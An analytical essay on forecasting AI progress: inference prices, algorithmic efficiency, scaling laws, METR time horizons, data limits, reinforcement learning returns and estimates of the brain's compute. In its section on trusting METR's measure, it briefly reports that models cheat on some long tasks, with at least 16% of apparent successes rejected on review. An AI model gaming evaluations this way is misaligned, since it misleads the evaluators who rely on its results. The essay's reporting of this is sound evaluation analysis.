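The cost of using a model can fall for different reasons than the cost of training one. Developers now train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as would be most efficient for training alone, so that a smaller, cheaper-to-run model can reach the same ability.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast the price of using AI has fallen. They took archived prices per token from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model may charge little per token but use a great many of them. They then fitted

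log(price) = constant + b₁ · (score) + b₂ · (time)

where b₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. (They transformed the scores first, since a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%.) The main results include only models that no earlier model beat on both price and score.

The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on AIME, a mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, the estimate was a factor of 4.7 a year, but the data were too limited to show that the price fell at all.

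Some of the fall came from competition and better chips. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than their costs. To remove the effect of hardware, they assumed that the same computing gets 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.4.

| Source of the yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
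| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| Hardware | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Algorithms | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Total | 5.3x | 11.7x |

That leaves about 3x a year for algorithms, with 90% intervals from roughly 1.5x to 7x or 8x. Including all open-weight models, even those that were never the best value, lowers the estimated contribution of algorithms to 1.9x on AIME and to nothing on GPQA Diamond.

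This 3x does not confirm the 3x for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists together three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months, but one is for training, another is for the price of use, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Although older abilities have become cheaper to use, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by 3x to 18x a year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending per question.

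### How experiments turn into better algorithms

Larger computers make existing algorithms more valuable, and they also help researchers find new ones. Whitfill and colleagues describe this second effect with a more general form of the earlier equation for chip research, putting experiments in place of researchers:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and E is the computing power used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when E increases. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the rate of progress; if λ is lower, doubling E raises the rate by less. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β were zero, a constant E would keep A growing exponentially.

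Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A ∝ E^λ / A^β

This rate is steady only if the right-hand side stays constant, so E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. If g_E and g_A are the growth rates of E and A on a logarithmic scale, then

λ · g_E = β · g_A

and therefore

g_A = (λ/β) · g_E

In the long run, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental computing. Progress speeds up if they are improving more slowly than this, and slows if they are improving faster, because ideas then get harder to find faster than additional experiments can offset.

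Companies don't regularly publish how much computing they use for experiments, but OpenAI's total compute spending is growing about 3x a year, against Anthropic's 4x, according to Epoch AI. Each dollar also buys more computing than the year before, so 4x a year is a fair guess for E. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which gives

4^0.95 ≈ 3.7x a year

for algorithms. This is close to the measured rates, but it's not an independent check because the value of λ/β comes from past progress in the first place.

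If E stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but no longer exponentially. If λ and β both equal 1, efficiency would rise by the same amount every year. Starting from a rate of 3x a year, it would grow 12-fold in ten years, compared with 59,000-fold if that rate held.

### Are experiments or researchers the bottleneck?

The equation leaves out researchers, who might find ways to learn more from the same computers, and it may leave out other limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers shortages of human labor and of computing for experiments, for running AI systems and for training. A shortage of any one of these could slow progress even if the others were plentiful.

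Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much companies change their mix of two inputs when relative prices change. An elasticity above 1 means one input can largely replace the other, while 0 means the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

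The answer depended on how they counted computing. The elasticity was 2.6 when they counted raw operations, so researchers could replace computing quite easily. It fell to −0.1, which is effectively zero, when they counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. Frontier models had grown so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to researchers, even as each operation became cheaper.

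The study can't show which version is right, because it has only 27 observations and didn't measure research computing. Whitfill and Wu instead assumed that research computing was always a third of training compute. That assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, even though the second version depends on that number. Whitfill and colleagues use a very different figure, with final training runs taking only a tenth of OpenAI's research and training compute.

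One argument that finding better algorithms takes little computing power is that researchers can test ideas in small experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and may learn to do it better. If a run a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can do a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. For example, the Transformer was already about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, so little compute that researchers could have noticed the advantage without a giant data center. Changes to training data are also easy to test on small models.

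But small experiments miss some important improvements. The flaw in the Kaplan scaling laws hardly showed in small models, and reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. Using small experiments to cut the computing power needed a thousandfold also helps only once. If frontier models keep growing and the experiments have to grow with them, the computing power needed will rise just as fast as before. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and note that nobody outside the AI companies has the data to settle the question.

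Researchers and experiments probably both matter. Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version of the equation that gives researchers a weight of about two-thirds and experiments one-third. In this version, a slowdown in computing alone would have a smaller effect, because OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6x a year.

### What slower hardware would do to algorithms

If experiments keep their present share of computing and λ/β does not change, algorithmic progress will slow in proportion to the slowdown in computing growth, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the resulting yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency for the three paths after 2030, with the total gain from 2030 to 2041 in brackets. It assumes that experimental computing now grows 4x a year.

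| Path after 2030 | Growth of experimental computing | If algorithms now improve 3x a year | If they now improve 10x a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending levels off | 1.3x | 1.2x (10x) | 1.5x (120x) |
| Factories keep expanding | 1.56x | 1.4x (48x) | 2.1x (3,400x) |
| AI enlarges the economy | 2x | 1.7x (420x) | 3.2x (320,000x) |

If algorithms kept improving 3x a year, they would improve 177,000x over the same eleven years, compared with 48x on the middle path. A forecast that assumes hardware progress slows after 2030 but algorithms keep improving 3x a year could therefore overstate effective compute in 2041 several thousandfold.

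The slowdown would be gradual, so algorithms would keep improving faster in the early 2030s than the table suggests. According to the equation, once the gap between the actual growth rate of A and its new steady rate is small, it halves about every ln 2 / (λ · g_E) years. If λ is 1, this takes half a year when E grows 4x a year, as it does today, but 1.6 years when E grows 1.56x a year. It takes longer if λ is smaller.

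More researchers could also soften the slowdown. In the version with both inputs, algorithms on the middle path still improve 1.55x a year if the number of researchers keeps growing 1.6x a year. But that would mean 176 times as many researchers by 2041. If their number grew only 1.1x a year, algorithms would improve just 1.2x a year, unless AI systems did much of the research.

The biggest reason to doubt the table is its assumption that future ideas will resemble past ones. Forethought argues that each larger scale of training makes new kinds of improvement possible, so researchers using the enormous computers of 2030 could still have many good ideas to find even if growth in computing then slowed. That could happen, but there are only a few examples of such ideas from the last decade, and one of them produced most of the measured gain.

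## What does more computing power buy in ability?

A slowdown in computing and algorithms matters for AGI only to the extent that AI's abilities depend on them. Larger training runs reduce a model's error slowly and predictably, while the length of tasks AI can complete has grown much faster. By one estimate, ten times the training compute with unchanged methods lets AI complete tasks a little under three times as long. But that estimate is based mostly on tasks a computer can grade, and AI is weaker at work that needs judgment. Two sources of past gains, human text and cheap increases in reinforcement learning, may also be running low.

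### Scaling laws

The scaling law in the last section predicts a model's error from its training compute alone. DeepMind's Chinchilla study fitted a more detailed one:

error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens of text it is trained on. The error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The first term, 1.69, is the part of the error that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the compute is roughly 6 · N · D.

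The Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937

With ten times the compute, N and D can each be 3.2 times as large:

1.69 + 0.057 + 0.118 = 1.865

A tenfold increase in computing power cuts the total error by less than 4%, but it cuts the part that training can remove by 29%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining removable error by 29% again, so each one brings a smaller absolute improvement than the one before. The exact rate is uncertain. For example, results from Gundlach and colleagues' small Transformers imply a cut of 19% rather than 29%.

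The typical chance that the model gives to the correct token rises only from 14.4% to 15.5%. But many tokens are either easy, like the end of a common word, or almost impossible to guess, like a stranger's name, so much of the improvement has to come from the rest, where it helps to know a fact or follow an argument.

Small improvements also add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that makes mistakes on 1% of steps succeeds 37% of the time, and one that makes them on 0.5% of steps succeeds 61% of the time. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time, from 69 steps to 138.

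However, the formula can't predict which abilities a model will have, so researchers have to measure them directly. Error is an average over all kinds of text, so two models with the same error may differ greatly in arithmetic or programming. The formula also doesn't cover what a model learns in post-training.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurement is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) named it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The human working time indicates how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

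METR's 2026 suite had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of the successful attempts. Each AI model then attempts every task about six times. For each model, METR fits the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b).

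| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about one work week |

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

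The horizon doubled every seven months up to 2025, or 3.3x a year, and has since grown faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for the period after 2023 as a doubling every 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), or about 7x a year. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 10x a year. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from the same report.

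Even people who follow the subject closely have underestimated progress. In January, Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The seven-month trend implied slightly under 20. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks.

### How far to trust the measure

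METR has few very long tasks, so its recent estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Models also cheat on some long tasks. Metavert reports that METR rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours after reviewing them.

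The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Plausible errors could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and true growth would be faster than measured.

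The same proportional increase in time horizon can be a larger or smaller step in difficulty, depending on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task was for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rises fairly steadily above 30 minutes, so this unevenness matters more for the growth from GPT-4 to early 2025 than for growth since then.

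METR's tasks are unusually tidy, which matters more for AGI. They come with clear instructions, need no background knowledge of a particular project, and have answers that a program can mark. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and an experienced employee might do it much faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

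*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

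Data from real work point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such company data with METR-style horizons. METR had not measured the newest models, so Naam estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% reliability, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. For the best models of September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

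The gap is probably real, but the 80% threshold exaggerates it. Some requests at work are impossible as stated, or depend on information the agent was never given. If one request in six fails for these reasons, the agent must succeed on 96% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's agents do far better at a 50% threshold, since they complete almost half of the tasks that take a few hours.

If horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would put them about a year and a half behind at the newest growth rate, or three years at the old one. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's between June and October 2026. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but if this continued, horizons on real work would fall further behind those on the benchmark.

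### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of abilities. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of each model by finding the values that best fit the models' scores on those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. If effective compute grows 15x a year (5x from training compute, multiplied by 3x from algorithms), it gains about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. If the 6 points came entirely from that growth, each tenfold increase in effective compute added about 5 points. The other 8 points a year came with reasoning, which developers added when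 training runs were already very large.

The same progress in AI can appear as a straight line on the ECI and as an exponential rise in the time horizon. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of heating. Without such units, whether progress looks exponential or seems to be slowing down depends on the measure as much as on the AI. Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by predicting when AI will be able to do particular things, such as complete a month-long task.

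### The stock of human text

The Chinchilla formula assumes that developers can always find more text. The study found that training is most efficient with about 20 tokens per weight, so the compute is

6 · (D/20) · D = 0.3 · D²

A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, which is likely by 2030, would therefore use about 580 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

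Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text for up to four passes works almost as well as using new text, and that further passes quickly lose value. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens would be worth up to 1,200 trillion new ones, enough for a run of about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The 2041 run on the middle path, in which factories keep expanding, would need about seven times as much.

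Developers could still train larger models on the same text, but according to the formula, model size would by then account for only a quarter of the removable error, and only more text could reduce the rest. The shortage may come earlier than calculated, because developers often use far more than 20 tokens per weight. Private text, images and video could delay it.

AI-written text is the main alternative to human writing. A model trained on unfiltered output from similar models gains little new information, and its writing becomes less varied after several rounds. AI-written text is much more useful when a check can separate good examples from bad ones, such as running tests on a program or verifying a proof by computer. Reinforcement learning trains models directly on the results of such checks.

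### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. This requires problems and a way to mark the answers, but no human examples. Reinforcement learning has therefore helped most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where the result may take years to become clear and people may still disagree about it.

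The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning yields poor returns on compute. He used OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose steadily with each tenfold increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning or to answer each question, but the line for reinforcement learning was only about half as steep. A gain that takes 10 times as much compute when answering would therefore take 100 times as much in reinforcement learning.

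One reason is that the model learns little from each attempt. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens and then finds out only whether it passed or failed, it receives at most one bit of information. In pretraining, it would get feedback on every token. However, that one bit concerns something developers care about, while much of what a model learns in pretraining is of no use for the task.

These poor returns mattered little at first because reinforcement learning was a small part of training. Ord estimated that developers had already scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as total compute.

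A different drawback of longer thinking is that users pay for it every time. Longer thinking also explains much of the gap between what models can do immediately and what they can do as agents. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, which had doubled only about once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the horizons aren't directly comparable, but the difference in growth rates suggests that reasoning and tools have produced much of the recent progress.

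### Has progress run into diminishing returns?

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) makes the broadest claim that extra compute now adds less ability, concluding that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI. The paper draws an S-curve relating training compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and treats a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷.

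The curve can't support that conclusion. Exam scores can't exceed 100%, so every exam shows diminishing returns once models do well on it. Shukla also fixed the curve using only two models, and one of them seems to be in the wrong place. The paper gives Llama 3 70B about 10²⁴ FLOP, but training 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, at six operations per weight per token, takes about 6 × 10²⁴. And if a score of 90% meant AGI, the curve would imply that AGI needs only about 10²⁵ FLOP, which developers had already used by 2025.

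The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring horizons of eight hours by August 2025 (ryan_greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). Developers did scale it up, but no large jump followed. The horizon's doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, so progress sped up only moderately. This fits Ord's argument well.

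But the slowdown that argument might suggest had not appeared by late 2026. METR's horizon kept doubling at least as fast as before. METR also studied progress at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found ECI scores had risen about twice as fast (range 1.3x to 3x) since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, and that METR saw no strong diminishing returns.

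Progress in pretraining seems to have picked up again too. According to a November 2026 METR report, OpenAI's pretraining error has recently been falling faster. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and solved the problem around March 2026. It then applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. If so, much of the acceleration was catching up and won't continue at the same pace.

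Ord may therefore be right about reinforcement learning even though overall progress has not slowed. Developers found other sources of improvement in time, as one would expect if progress comes from overlapping S-curves. The results of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that scaling had reached a wall in 2025. They are much weaker evidence about the 2030s, when computing itself will probably grow more slowly.

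### If computing slows, how much do time horizons slow?

Whitfill and colleagues tried to answer this directly. They start by assuming that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency:

Y = F(A · C)

Growth rates on a logarithmic scale then satisfy

g_Y = γ · (g_C + g_A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. In the long run, as the last section showed, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental computing. If training and experimental computing both grow at the same rate g, then

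g_Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

The horizon and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant. This implies that if computing grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

They estimate that γ is about 0.454, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. The scaling law alone would suggest a smaller gain, because if mistakes fell by 29%, in line with the removable error, the horizon would become only 1.4 times as long. One possible reason for the difference is that better models also notice and correct more of their mistakes.

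With λ/β at 0.95, the full multiplier is 0.454 × 1.95 = 0.89. If computing grows 4x a year, the horizon should grow by a factor of 4^0.89, or about 3.4x a year, close to the 3.3x that METR measured up to 2025.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within the families, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. That rose to 95% after correcting for models with an inefficient balance of size and training text. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and the returns seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

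The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI completes month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the tasks AI can complete at 80% reliability are shorter at the start, so more of the remaining growth has to happen after growth in computing has slowed.

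This forecast's starting point is already out of date. Continuing the seven-month trend from GPT-5 would give a horizon of one work week in early 2028. The main forecast puts that milestone two years later than the trend, and a second version, where γ falls as compute grows, puts it seven years later. But GPT-6 Astra reached about a week in 2026. Even if METR's estimate is 2.3 times too high, AI is ahead of the trend and far ahead of both forecasts. A month is only about two doublings longer than a week, so AI will probably complete month-long tasks of METR's kind well before 2033, and perhaps before growth in computing starts to slow.

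The faster growth is also a problem for the theory, because the horizon's growth rate has risen by well over half since 2023 while growth in training compute has not sped up to match. Something besides compute must have contributed, most likely reasoning. A forecaster can assume either that this boost was temporary or that it will keep adding to growth in the same proportion.

The table shows both cases for the paths after 2030, assuming that computing for research and training now grows 4x a year and that the horizon's doubling time lengthens by the same factor as computing's.

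| Path after 2030 | Growth of computing per year | Doubling time, based on the 2019–2025 trend (7 months) | Doubling time, based on the trend since 2023 (129 days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending levels off | 1.3x | 37 months | 22 months |
| Factories keep expanding | 1.56x | 22 months | 13 months |
| AI enlarges the economy | 2x | 14 months | 8 months |

On the middle path, the horizon would grow about 66-fold between 2030 and 2041 if it follows the older trend, and about 1,000-fold if it follows the newer one. Growth in the 2030s will probably be slower than the newer trend, because developers can add reasoning to their models only once.

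All these figures rely on the last section's equation, in which extra researchers, human or AI, have no effect. Accounting for human researchers would change the figures only slightly. Halving the growth of computing would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the equation also excludes a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, as Whitfill and colleagues state. If such a loop begins, horizons could keep growing quickly after computing slows, and the forecast would no longer apply.

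## How much computing power would AGI need?

Forecasters can use growth in computing power to predict when AGI will arrive only if they also know how much computing it needs. The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so most estimates start there. They range from 10¹⁴ to 10²¹ operations a second for running a human-level mind, and from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP for training one. Judging by today's AI, the highest estimates for running such a mind look far too high, but today's AI also shows that current methods need more computing for training than the lowest training estimates.

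### Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

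The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. As a check, Moravec noted that the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of that power, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This check is weak because no separate evidence supports that fraction.

Moravec assumed that nobody would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person, so human-like machines would not arrive until enough computing power cost about $1,000. By extending the price trend, he estimated that this would happen before 2030.

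Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay from 2001, counted the connections between neurons instead:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶

Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach this by 2010 and $1,000 computers between 2020 and 2023, much as he had in a 1999 book. His 2005 book predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, by being indistinguishable from a human in conversation, by 2029, and that a "singularity", a profound transformation of human capability, would come around 2045. By then, the computers built each year would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that he gives no reason why the transformation should wait until computers are that powerful.

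### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Predicted date | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ per second for $1,000 | before 2030 | roughly reached by 2025 |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer | 2010 | about 2012 |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2020–2023 | about 2042 at the present pace |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | deadline still ahead |

At its 2025 price of $26,000, an H100 gave about 4 × 10¹³ operations a second per $1,000. Blackwell chips are better value, and $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 today, so Moravec's target has roughly been met. This comparison counts only the chip, and it treats the simple arithmetic of AI chips as equal to the general-purpose instructions Moravec had in mind. By the same measure, Kurzweil's target is about 300 times too expensive. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, that target will be met in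 about 2042.

Moravec's success is also partly due to his revising his estimates. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) gives his estimates for the brain as 10¹² in 1974, 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The last increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of number of neurons. In 1974 Moravec had thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could produce the necessary computer in about ten years.

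Both forecasters predicted AI's abilities better than their reasoning would suggest. Moravec compared AI to a flood that had covered arithmetic, was reaching chess and theorem proving, and would cover social interaction and physical skill by about 2050. AI can now do much of programming, but $1,000 computers weren't what made this possible. Companies train a model once on an enormous machine and share it among millions of users, so the price of one brain's worth of hardware was the wrong milestone. Moravec foresaw part of this. He expected factories to train robots' programs on supercomputers and copy the results into smaller machines.

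### How much computing does a brain do?

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The one Carlsmith trusts most counts the signals that neurons send each other. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each carries a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each one gives

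10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Kurzweil's figure falls within this range even though he assumes that connections are at least 200 times as active, because he also assumes that there are fewer of them and that each activation takes only one operation.

A second method scales up from computer vision. A network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to recognize objects in images as fast as people do. Dividing by the share of the brain that does similar work gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, though Carlsmith calls some of the inputs "very made-up". A third method uses Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, and Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain would take more FLOP/s than that. Carlsmith covers the fourth method, based on how fast the brain moves information, only briefly. The report concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s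 is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least about 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. Their estimate includes a factor of roughly 1,000 because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. In one experiment, an artificial network needed about 1,000 units to imitate a single neuron. They include another factor of 100 because a neuron also computes when it doesn't fire.

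The second factor is partly a mistake, because Carlsmith's range already includes up to a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. The first factor reflects a real disagreement about how much biological detail a computer would have to copy. With 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s allows 10,000 operations a second per neuron, while 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s allows one to ten billion.

Estimates for the retina show how much depends on this choice. Moravec estimated that doing the retina's apparent job takes 10⁹ operations a second, but Carlsmith estimates that networks trained to predict the firing of its cells would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. Moravec left out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion. Even so, predicting every signal is probably much harder than producing equally useful vision. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a synapse would not need hundreds of proteins if a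 single number could describe it. But the number of proteins is weak evidence of how much a synapse computes, because living cells also need proteins to grow, repair themselves and learn.

### What a human-level mind would cost to run

The table converts these estimates into H100s, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The price is $2.50 per chip-hour, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for very large buyers in 2023.

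| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100s | Cost per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | $0.25 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 | $2.50 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 | $50 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰–10²¹ | 100,000–1 million | $250,000–$2.5 million |

A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast at 8 bits, so the last row becomes 40,000 to 400,000 on that chip. The Colossus 2 data center could run about 1.5 million minds by Carlsmith's central estimate, but no more than 15 by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's.

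Memory requirements could raise the low estimates. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100,000 GB. An H100 holds 80 GB, so storing that much would take 1,250 of them, even if one were fast enough to do the arithmetic. Running a single mind would then cost over $3,000 an hour. The cost per mind would fall toward $2.50 an hour if about a thousand copies ran together and shared one set of stored weights, as happens when many people use the same model today.

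### Why training takes more than running

Training requires running a model over and over. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the example of an image network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much, to train.

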